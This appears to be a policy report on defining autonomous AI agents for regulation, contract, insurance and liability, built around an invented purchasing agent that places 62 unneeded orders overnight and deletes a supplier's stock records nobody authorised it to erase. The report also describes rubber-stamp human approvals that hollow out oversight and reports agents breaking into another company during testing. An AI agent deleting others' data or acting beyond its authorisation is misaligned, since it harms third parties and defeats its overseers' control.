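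Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy, where review matters most, tended to approve more actions without close review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

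An extra approval step can reduce real oversight. Suppose the payment agent makes 400 payments a month, 40 of them above €500, and the clerk takes two minutes to check each of those 40. After the €480 mistake, the company requires approval for every payment but gives the clerk no more time. The clerk now has 12 seconds per payment and starts clicking "approve" without opening the invoices. The share of payments logged as human-approved rises from 10% to 100%, while the share the clerk actually checks falls from 10% to zero.

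The measures described above would mostly record this as an improvement. Someone inspecting the code would find that the agent always consults a person, and someone classifying its tool calls would see a human involved in each payment. To find out whether the clerk is really checking the invoices, the company could put a few fake ones in the queue and count how many the clerk rejects.

Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, and shouldn't require them to approve every action. Its evidence on approvals supports the second claim, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt their users less. There is less evidence that monitoring works. In Anthropic's February study, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or corrections, and next most often because it was slow or doing too much. In the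 survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Monitoring is also a poor safeguard for bank transfers, because the money may be gone by the time the clerk notices a mistake.

### Disclosure and access to evidence

Developers publish little that would let an outsider check how safely their agents run. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy levels had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Across all 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 and no information on outside testing for 23. They also found no documented way to stop four of the agents, although the definition of level 5 assumes that the user at least has an off switch. They relied on public documents and correspondence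 with developers, so some companies may have done tests they didn't disclose.

The table shows what evidence each method needs and who usually has it.

| Method | Evidence needed | Who holds it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-role levels | How the agent involves its user, from tests or documents | The developer for default settings; the operator for the settings in use | Whether the user pays attention |
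| Code inspection | Orchestration code | The developer, or anyone if the code is public | Settings stored elsewhere; the reviewer's competence |
| Tool counts | Public tool listings and downloads | Anyone | Whether agents use the tools, and under what supervision |
| Probes inside the model | The model's internal activity | The model's developer | The operator's permissions |
| Usage records | Sessions, tool calls and approvals | The company that runs the model or product | Checks that happen outside the product |
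| Surveys | Users' own accounts | The researchers | Habits that users don't notice or admit |
| Planted errors | Responses to a staged mistake | Whoever runs the test | How people behave when the stakes are real |

The developer of the payment agent's model might see a request to transfer €600 but not the clerk's approval, which happens in the software firm's product. The software firm has the code, and the company knows its own payment limit and how much time it gives the clerk. An investigator would need evidence from all three, and some of it may not exist. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

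## One agent failure tested against each definition

The following case is invented. A German pump manufacturer and its subsidiary in Massachusetts use an AI agent to buy parts. A software firm developed the agent on top of another company's frontier model and sells it under its own name. Employees approve the agent's first 12 orders one at a time. All 12 are sensible, so the manufacturer switches on automatic approval for orders below €50,000.

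One night, the agent places 62 orders in nine hours for parts that nobody needs. The orders total €2.4 million, and each is below the limit. The agent also deletes stock records that a supplier shares with the manufacturer. The logs contain no sign of an intruder, and nobody knows why the agent did this.

The average order was about €38,700, and no single order exceeded the agent's authority. The manufacturer had capped the size of an order but not the number of orders or their total value. The agent's authority to delete the records is less clear. Its login allowed deletion, but nobody at either company had decided that it should delete anything.

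### The EU AI Act

The agent is an AI system, the software firm is its provider and the manufacturer is its deployer. The Act applies even if the software firm is American, because it covers companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) notes.

The agent is not high-risk, because buying pump parts is not a use listed in Annex III and the agent is not a safety component of a product. Both companies must support AI literacy among their staff, and the software firm must generally ensure that people who deal with the agent know it is AI. Neither company has to limit the agent's spending or report what happened.

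The model's developer has more duties, including reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, because a frontier model almost certainly exceeds the computation threshold for systemic risk. The only outcome on the Act's list that might fit is "serious harm to property or the environment". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines 68 terms used in the Act, but not "property". The unwanted parts are undamaged, and the manufacturer has only lost money on them. The deleted records are more likely to qualify, especially if the supplier has no backup, but a regulator would have to accept that data can be property and that the harm was serious.

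Even then, the developer may never hear of the incident, because the Act does not require the manufacturer or the software firm to tell the developer.

### Who pays for the parts

Massachusetts law governs the subsidiary's orders. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the state's version of the rule on electronic agents, it doesn't matter whether a supplier's website accepted an order automatically or a salesperson read it and clicked "accept". The subsidiary owes the price either way, unless it can rely on the law of mistake. Moving the subsidiary to another state would rarely change this. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and the federal statute on electronic transactions also applies.

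General contract law governs the parent company's orders in Germany. If Germany enacted UNCITRAL's Model Law, Article 7 would treat the orders as the manufacturer's own, however unexpected they were. But Article 7 leaves other rules on the consequences in place, so a claim based on mistake would still be possible.

The optional exception in Article 8 could produce different results for different suppliers. If one supplier received 30 orders for the same valve overnight, from a customer that normally buys a few each month, it should probably have realised that something was wrong. A supplier that received a single €38,000 order had no reason to suspect anything. The manufacturer might therefore avoid paying for the 30 orders but still have to pay for the single one. The manufacturer would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the agent's actions, and a supplier could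 reply that a company that sets no overall limit should expect its agent to buy too much occasionally.

The parties could deal with this in advance by agreeing on their own attribution procedure. For instance, a supply contract could require a person to confirm any order that takes a customer above a daily total. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this kind of trade between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 working draft.

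None of these rules clearly covers the deletion, because deleting stock records doesn't form a contract. The supplier would have to rely on its data-sharing agreement with the manufacturer or on general liability law.

### Data protection and catastrophic risk

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because the agent made no decision about a natural person. If the deleted records included the names and contact details of the supplier's employees, the GDPR's rules on data security could apply.

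If the model is large enough for California's SB 53 to apply, its developer should already have published the governance framework and transparency reports that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes. But the developer has no critical safety incident to report, because nobody was hurt and the loss would have to be more than 300 times larger to exceed $1 billion. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The manufacturer could try to report the failure this way, but the office would have no reason to treat it as a critical safety incident.

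### Insurance

The US subsidiary has a general liability (CGL) policy with the ISO exclusion CG 40 47. Like the heating agent, the purchasing agent meets the form's definition of generative AI, but the exclusion makes no difference to this claim. The policy doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the unwanted orders. It normally wouldn't cover the deleted records either, because standard CGL wording doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property.

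The exclusion would matter if someone were injured. Suppose a technician installs one of the unwanted valves because it is on the shelf, and it bursts and burns a visitor. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, written for the construction industry, warns that insurers could deny claims for physical harm traceable to AI errors. The subsidiary could argue that the technician's choice caused the injury, but the words "arising out of" may require only some connection between the injury and the agent.

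A cyber policy probably won't pay for the parts either. The agent used valid accounts, and the purchasing software worked as the manufacturer had configured it, so there was no security failure. The deletion is harder to classify because, as with the PocketOS deletion, coverage depends on whether the policy treats going beyond the owner's permission as unauthorised access. The supplier's own cyber policy may be the best source of payment, because the supplier owned the records and can say it never allowed a customer to erase them. If that insurer pays, it may try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

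The software firm may have technology errors and omissions insurance. If the manufacturer sues, this policy is the most likely to pay the €2.4 million. It covers the firm's liability, so the manufacturer must first show that the firm is liable, and the firm will point out that the manufacturer chose the approval limit. An absolute AI exclusion like Berkley's would remove this cover.

Some affirmative AI policies might pay the manufacturer directly, depending on their wording, which is not public. A policy that listed the agent's approved permissions, as Zhu proposes, would probably not treat the 62 orders as breaching those permissions, since all of them complied with the €50,000 limit.

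### A US agency as the buyer

Suppose a US federal agency had bought the agent under a contract containing the GSA clause. The clause would apply because it names agentic systems and the agent would process government data. It would not apply if the manufacturer only sold pumps to the agency and used the agent for its own purchasing.

The contractor would have to protect the agency's data and disclose which language models it used. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the final clause also requires the contractor to provide guidance and technical capability where compliance depends on how the model is configured. This requirement comes close to the cause of the loss, but it concerns compliance with the clause, which doesn't limit spending. A €50,000 approval limit with no daily total could comply.

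The agency could suspend the agent immediately. It could also run automated assessments of the model for safety and other factors it chooses, as Will reports, but testing the model alone might not reveal a missing spending cap. The contractor might have to report the deletion as an incident, though this is doubtful because the agent had a valid login.

A federal agency might not owe the suppliers anything. As a rule, only officials with specific authority can commit the US government to a contract, so a supplier could not safely assume that an order from the agency's software was binding.

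### The model's evaluation score

Suppose METR had measured the model's 50% time horizon at 27 hours. That figure would be unrelated to the nine hours the agent spent ordering parts, because each order was a separate, short task that might take an experienced buyer 15 minutes.

With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the curve predicts that the model will fail at about 1.7% of 15-minute tasks. If the orders were independent, the manufacturer could expect about one bad order among the 62. All 62 were bad, so the errors almost certainly shared a cause. The agent might, for example, have misread an annual forecast as a monthly one and then competently bought the parts for it. A time horizon does not measure how far one mistake can spread before someone stops the agent.

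The score creates no duties here, and a purchasing error wouldn't show that the model had reached a threshold in its developer's safety framework.

### Results

The GSA row assumes that a US agency is the buyer. The other rows use the original case.

| Text | Is the condition met? | Who owes what? | What remains uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, system | AI system: yes. High-risk: no | Both companies support AI literacy; the software firm ensures disclosure to people | Little |
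| EU AI Act, model | Systemic risk: almost certainly | The developer evaluates the model, mitigates risks and reports serious incidents | Whether deleting the records seriously harmed "property" |
| Contract attribution | Orders: yes. Deletion: probably not | The manufacturer and subsidiary owe suppliers the price | Whether a mistake, or a supplier's suspicion, releases them from some orders |
| GDPR Article 22 | No | Nothing under this article | Little |
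| SB 53 | Frontier model: probably. Critical safety incident: no | The developer publishes its framework and reports; it need not report this event | How much computation the developer used |
| ISO exclusion CG 40 47 | Generative AI: yes | No payment, but CGL would not cover this loss anyway | How a court would treat a later injury |
| Cyber policies | Orders: probably not. Deletion: perhaps | The supplier's insurer may pay to restore the records | Whether exceeding permission counts as unauthorised access |
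| Software firm's technology-error policy | Yes, if the manufacturer makes a claim and no AI exclusion applies | The insurer pays for covered liability and defence costs | Whether the firm is liable |
| GSA clause | Yes | The contractor protects data, discloses models and gives certain notices; the agency may suspend use | Whether the deletion is a reportable incident |
| Evaluation score | No threshold crossed by this event | Nothing | How well the score predicts repeated errors |

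### A human approves every order

Suppose the manufacturer had never switched on automatic approval, and a night-shift employee had approved all 62 orders. No answer in the table would clearly change. The agent would still be an AI system and still not high-risk, the ISO definition would still fit its language model, and the manufacturer would still owe the suppliers.

The approvals would weaken the manufacturer's position in two disputes. It would struggle to argue under Article 8 that it could not have expected orders its own employee had approved. The software firm could also blame the employee, which might reduce any compensation and therefore what the firm's insurer pays.

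The employee had almost nine minutes per order, enough time to check it properly. But each order might have looked reasonable on its own. To notice the problem, the employee would have needed to see the night's total or compare the orders with the stock already in the warehouse.

An approval rule for orders would not have prevented the deletion, because deleting a record isn't placing an order. The manufacturer could truthfully say that a human approved every purchase, even though the agent erased another company's data without asking anyone.

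### A fixed-rule script replaces the model

Suppose an ordinary script reorders a part whenever recorded stock falls below a set level. A faulty data feed shows every shelf as empty, so the script places the same 62 orders, and a badly written clean-up rule deletes the supplier's records. The loss is the same, but using a script changes the answer under more definitions than either of the other two changes does.

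The script does not infer anything, so it isn't an AI system under the EU AI Act, and the provider and deployer no longer have duties under it. There is no model, so no developer has duties under the Act or SB 53, and METR has nothing to evaluate. The GSA clause no longer applies because the product has no language model.

The ISO exclusion also no longer applies, because the definition in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) requires training on data, and nobody trained the script that way. A CGL insurer still would not pay for the parts, but the change could restore cover if a faulty valve later injured someone.

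The distinction between an agent and a script could matter most financially under the software firm's technology-error policy. If the policy has an absolute AI exclusion, the insurer could refuse a claim about the agent but would probably have to cover one about the script. The manufacturer's chance of recovering €2.4 million might then depend on which kind of software caused the error, particularly if the software firm is too small to pay without insurance.

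Contract attribution stays the same, because the US rules and the Model Law both cover programs that follow fixed rules. The results under the cyber policies don't change either, because the script had the same login and permissions as the agent.

### The agent screens job applicants

Finally, suppose the manufacturer uses the agent to screen job applications, and it rejects 62 qualified people in nine hours. The agent places no orders, so the manufacturer has no suppliers to pay.

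The agent is now high-risk because filtering job applications is an Annex III use, as Addleshaw Goddard notes. The European Commission gives the example of a system that searches CV databases and produces a shortlist. The Commission concludes that no exemption applies, because the system influences the outcome.

The software firm would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and the manufacturer would have to assign competent people to oversee the agent. If the rejections broke EU rules against discrimination, they could count as a serious incident, which the firm would have to report. But these duties do not apply until 2 December 2027.

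GDPR Article 22 already applies. Rejecting applicants significantly affects them, so the manufacturer would need one of the article's exceptions to let the agent decide alone. If a manager genuinely reviewed the applications, Article 22 might no longer apply, but the agent would still be high-risk under the AI Act.

The other answers change less. The model's developer keeps its duties, and the model's evaluation score is the same. The GSA clause would still protect a US agency that used the agent for hiring. The rejected applicants' claims would more likely fall under employment practices insurance than under a CGL or cyber policy, so the manufacturer would have to check its employment practices policy for an AI exclusion.

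The boundary between buying and hiring isn't always obvious. The Commission's example includes shortlists of contractors who are natural persons. If the manufacturer bought an agent intended to select freelance repair technicians as well as spare parts, the agent might be high-risk even though both companies called it purchasing software.

### Missing duties and duties that miss the failure

In the original case, a daily limit of €200,000 would have stopped the agent after about five orders. None of the texts required such a limit, though the reasons differ.

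The EU AI Act leaves a gap because its risk management, logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Those duties might have led the companies to set a daily limit. Neither the software firm nor the manufacturer has to report the loss to a regulator, and SB 53 has no reporting duty for an incident this small. To regulate purchasing agents, a legislator would have to create new duties or extend the existing ones to more systems.

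Other duties apply but don't address the failure. Staff training in AI literacy might have taught the manufacturer to cap total spending, but the Act doesn't require the training to cover this. The model's developer must evaluate its model for systemic risks, but can do so without knowing how much any customer lets an agent spend. Under the GSA clause, a contractor could protect all the agency's data while its agent bought useless parts. GSA could fix this without changing its definition of an agentic system, by adding spending limits to the configuration guidance that contractors must provide.

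Contract law addresses the failure only for the orders, where it determines who owes the suppliers. A possible bill for €2.4 million gives the manufacturer a strong reason to set a safe limit, though contract law doesn't require one. These rules give no such protection to the supplier whose records were deleted, which had no control over the agent's settings.

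## What general liability law covers and what it leaves open

None of the texts applied to the purchasing agent required anyone to limit its spending. Some researchers blame results like this on bad definitions, arguing that if legislators misunderstand what an agent is, the rules won't address what makes it dangerous. Even then, if an agent did serious damage, someone would probably have breached a duty or owe compensation, because negligence, contract and product liability don't depend on whether a machine was autonomous. But these areas of law mostly take effect after the damage, and they don't cover every loss.

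### The case that agents escape the rules

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare eleven official, academic and industry descriptions of agents with the technical documentation of six AI developers. They find four recurring errors:

- Anthropomorphism: guidance from New South Wales describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide", although a language model only predicts text.
- Architectural conflation: the EU's data protection supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents, which leaves out a single agent with access to a live database.
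- The levels-of-autonomy fallacy: the EU AI Act and NIST treat autonomy as a matter of degree.
- The learning-and-memory myth: the Bank of Singapore says its system improves through "memory and learning", but the underlying model stays the same and other software adds stored text to its input.

Osmond and Jego conclude that the rules are both too broad and too narrow. Rules about "reasoning" cover software that never acts but omit the engineering decisions that determine an agent's risk, such as which tools it can use and what data it can change.

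The survey's most convincing criticism is of architectural conflation, and it applies equally to the OECD's distinction between AI agents and agentic AI. But the survey is weak evidence of a gap in the law, because only one of its eleven texts, the EU AI Act, is legislation. Another is a bank's press release, and a mistake in it doesn't relieve anyone of a duty. The survey also leaves out negligence, contract and product liability.

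Technically, storing a memory doesn't change the agent's model, but that matters less to a victim. If the payment agent stores a false note that a supplier has changed banks, it may pay the wrong account every month.

Osmond and Jego also argue that the Act can't handle a company that takes someone else's model, builds an agent around it and connects it to a customer database. They describe the provider as the creator of the underlying model. But under the Act the finished system also has a provider, which can be a company that builds an agent for its own use.

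*Ahead of the Curve: Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 report from the nonprofit The Future Society, describes how companies could share the work of identifying risks. Model providers would identify general ways an agent could cause harm, system providers would work out more specific scenarios, and deployers might only have to fill in a form. The report gives model providers particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and money.

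So the Act does provide for agents built from several companies' parts. But Staes-Polet calls it an open question whether an agent qualifies as high-risk, and most of the duties on systems depend on the answer. A policy brief from the University of Pavia, CERNAI (2026), argues that categories fixed in advance don't work well for agents, because the severity of the harm depends partly on what the agent does. The purchasing agent's loss supports this argument, since it lost €2.4 million doing a job the Act doesn't classify as high-risk.

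### Whether autonomy has degrees

A language model by itself turns one input into one output. Developers make it an agent by putting it in a loop, where the model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Osmond and Jego argue that this loop is what makes a system autonomous, and that autonomy is therefore a difference of structure, not degree.

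Whether a system runs in a loop doesn't reliably separate dangerous systems from safe ones, although the loop is a real difference that an inspector can find in the code. An agent might read public web pages in a loop for hours and do no damage, while a model that runs once and opens a valve could flood a building.

Osmond and Jego also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. This is a separate test, and its result for the payment agent depends on the size of the invoice. If the company raised the approval limit from €500 to €5,000, the loop would stay the same, but a single unchecked payment could lose ten times as much. The loop can help a drafter decide whether a system is an agent, but to estimate how much harm the system could do unchecked, the drafter also needs its limits and approval rules, which come in degrees.

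Their own proposed definition has the same problem. It requires "minimal human intervention", so a court would still have to decide how much intervention is minimal.

### Negligence and the first court rulings

To win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. Suppose the supplier sues the manufacturer because the purchasing agent deleted the supplier's stock records. The court would ask whether a reasonable company would have given the agent a login that could delete those records, and it wouldn't need to decide whether the agent was autonomous.

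A claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and it is foreseeable that software with permission to delete records might delete the wrong ones. This weakens the defence that nobody could have predicted the deletion, which the manufacturer might raise. Osmond and Jego would partly agree with that defence, because they consider an agent's individual steps inherently unforeseeable.

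The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada owed him a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

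Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It called the argument "remarkable" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

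*Moffatt* has limited authority because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts. The chatbot in the case also only gave information; it didn't book or cancel anything. Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. In 2026 a higher court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, took a similar view. It held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misleading statements and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

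US courts have also ruled on the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal anti-hacking statute, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026 a district judge ordered a temporary ban, finding that a user's permission probably wasn't enough without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It held that Perplexity does not itself "access" Amazon's computers through the agent, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

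Vaughn, in *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*, interprets the ruling as making users liable instead of developers, which seems to go too far. The training company Enterprise DNA reports that the court left users' liability open and sent the case back for further proceedings. A ruling on who accesses a computer also doesn't settle who pays if an agent buys the wrong thing. Still, the case gives some support to concerns about definitions, because the meaning of "access" may put the developer outside this statute.

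I found no ruling that lets a company avoid liability because its AI acted alone. California's AB 316 expressly rules out that defence. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A negligence claim fails if the defendant was careful, but under product liability a manufacturer can be liable without fault if its product was defective and caused harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates its product liability rules and expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

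The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Its original wording was "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive it replaces covers products from before that date, so neither covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May. An agent placed on the market before 9 December stays under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software, though a substantial modification could bring it under the new ones.

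Member states must write the Directive into national law, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Victims there may have to wait for the new rights, because a directive generally can't impose duties on private companies by itself.

#### Who is liable

The software firm that sells the payment agent under its own name is its manufacturer. The developer of the underlying model may also be liable if the model was a defective component. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

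A company that only uses an agent isn't liable under the Directive. But it counts as a manufacturer if it develops one for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's agent without the maker's consent and then puts it into service.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider whether it can keep learning after it is sold. The European Union explains in the preamble that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so an agent that orders too many valves might be bad at purchasing without being defective in this sense.

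If a defective agent's dangerous action injures a bystander, the manufacturer owes the same compensation even if a deployer's employee approved the action. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim carelessly approved it.

#### Which harm counts

Only natural persons count as victims under the Directive, and it covers only some kinds of damage. The table assumes that a defect in the agent caused the harm.

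| Harm | Does the Directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A heating agent scalds a tenant | Yes | Personal injury, which also includes medically recognised psychological harm |
| It floods the tenant's furniture | Yes | Private property |
| It floods a shop's stock | No | Property used only for work |
| It ruins a laptop used for work and family | Yes | Property with some private use |
| An agent wipes a family's files, which cost €800 to recover | Yes | Private data |
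| An agent corrupts an address book of friends and clients | No | Data used partly for work |
| The payment agent pays the wrong supplier | No | Purely financial loss |
| A recruitment agent rejects older applicants | No | Discrimination alone doesn't count |

Victims in the excluded cases may have claims under other laws, such as contract or discrimination law. The Directive removes the old €500 deductible for property damage, and a manufacturer can't limit by contract what it owes a victim under the Directive.

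#### Proving a defect

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

If a defect, a causal link or both would be excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume them once the victim shows that they are likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would probably not cover well-known problems such as prompt injection.

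The AI Act's definitions can still affect these cases. A court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, and according to the preamble, this includes products that lack legally required logging. Because the Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, people harmed by most other agents can't rely on this presumption just because the product lacked logging.

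### Losses that companies bear themselves

The pump manufacturer can't recover its €2.4 million under the Directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. It would have to rely mainly on its contract with the software firm. If that contract capped the firm's liability at a year's fees of €60,000, the manufacturer could recover at most 2.5% of the loss, unless national law made the cap invalid.

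Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Moffatt could recover his loss because negligent misrepresentation is a recognised exception, but an agent that makes a bad purchase hasn't necessarily misled anyone. Consumers can face a similar problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details.

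### Proving fault

Where product liability doesn't apply, a victim who has no contract to rely on will often have to prove fault. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. A company could take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm, and the victim would bear the loss. However, Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that juries may in practice see unexpected behaviour as evidence of poor safeguards.

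The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules because it mainly gives regulators powers to supervise and fine companies and doesn't create a general right to compensation.

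### Defendants who can't pay

A successful claim is worth little if the defendant has no money. Suppose a small software firm's faulty settings cause its agent to injure someone, and the firm goes bankrupt. The victim could turn to the model's developer only if the model itself was defective. The Directive allows but doesn't require member states to compensate victims through special funds, and it doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance. Even if the firm is insured, its policy may exclude claims involving AI.

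This also weakens the incentive to be careful, because a firm with €200,000 in assets has little more to lose from a €2.4 million claim than from a €200,000 one. A larger company would have more reason to pay for testing and spending limits.

### Duties before harm occurs

General liability law doesn't directly require a company to test an agent, keep logs or report a near miss. A company that does none of this may never have to pay damages if it is lucky. Its failure to test could help a victim prove negligence, but missing logs might leave the victim unable to show what happened.

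Other EU laws fill part of this gap. The law firm Steptoe notes that agents can fall under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, the Cyber Resilience Act for digital products and the Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial companies. NIS2 covers many larger machinery makers, so the pump manufacturer might have to report the deletion if it was serious enough. The unwanted orders are less likely to require a report, because they didn't compromise any data or computer service.

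AI models can also cause harm while they are being tested. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover a model that its developer hasn't put on the market or into service, so even a private person whose files such a model destroyed would need another legal basis for a claim. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

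Regulators may be able to act sooner. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, as Jahangir (2026) discusses with the policy researcher Risto Uuk in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* The office could use these powers to identify a dangerous model before its release, but they don't cover the pump manufacturer's decision to let an agent place any number of orders below €50,000 each.

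## What a shared operational definition would need

An operational definition specifies what to measure and how, so that two people with the same evidence reach the same answer. No law, contract, insurance policy or test that applies to AI agents seems to define autonomous action this way. The closest precedent is self-driving cars, where engineers, lawmakers and insurers have worked on a similar problem for more than ten years.

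### The precedent of self-driving cars

SAE International first published its six levels of driving automation in 2014, in a document known as J3016. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task, including steering, braking and watching the road. At level 3, a person must take over when the system sends an alert, while at level 4 the car can stop safely if nobody responds. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how the document began as common terminology and later expanded to cover people's roles.

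In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, published a joint report on automated vehicles. They used much of the engineers' vocabulary but did not tie their legal test to a level, because a level expresses what the designers intended, and J3016 itself accepts that no complete set of tests can verify it. The commissions also needed a sharp line, because the person in the driving seat either has to watch the road or doesn't. The technology varies along a continuum, and an excellent driver-assistance system may look much like a self-driving one.

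Parliament then wrote its own test in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if one of its features is meant to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The transport secretary applies the test to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in city centres. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS says it expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

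Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, as it stood before the 2024 Act, the insurer must compensate the victim if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. A vehicle is "driving itself" if no individual is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored" by one.

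Even these two closely related tests can give different results. Suppose a nervous passenger watches the road for the whole trip, ready to grab the wheel. The car is still driving itself under the 2018 wording, because nobody needed to watch. It is arguably not travelling autonomously on that trip under the 2024 wording, though it still satisfies the self-driving test because it could have travelled autonomously.

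Engineers and lawmakers came to share a vocabulary and an interest in whether a person has to monitor the car, but kept separate rules on how safe the car must be, who commits an offence and who pays the victim.

Autonomy is easier to define for cars than for AI agents, because all cars perform the same task and a careful human driver is a familiar standard for it. An agent might write an email, pay a bill and delete a file within a minute, with different supervision for each. A definition for agents therefore has to start from the individual action.

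### The system and its permissions

The definition should name the assembled system, meaning the model, the software that runs it, its tools, its logins, its approval settings and any other agents it works with. The pump manufacturer's purchasing agent could not have ordered anything if its model had lacked access to suppliers' websites. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* likewise applies its test to a vehicle with a particular feature, not to the driving software alone.

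*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent broadly enough to include several agents acting together and copies an agent makes of itself. Without a rule like this, an operator could divide 62 orders among 62 copies and describe each copy as a system that had bought one thing.

The record of the system also needs a date, since any part of the system can change. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* lets a policy exclude an insured person's own losses if the accident resulted directly from software changes that the person made and the policy prohibited. To use that exclusion, the insurer must show which software was running. An insurer covering an AI agent would need the approval settings that applied when the loss occurred.

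A shared definition would need separate entries for what a system can do, what it is authorised to do and what it did. A car may be able to drive itself in cities but be authorised to drive itself only on motorways, and its self-driving feature may have been switched off when it crashed. If the only entry described the car as autonomous, an insurer could not tell from it whether the car was driving itself when it crashed.

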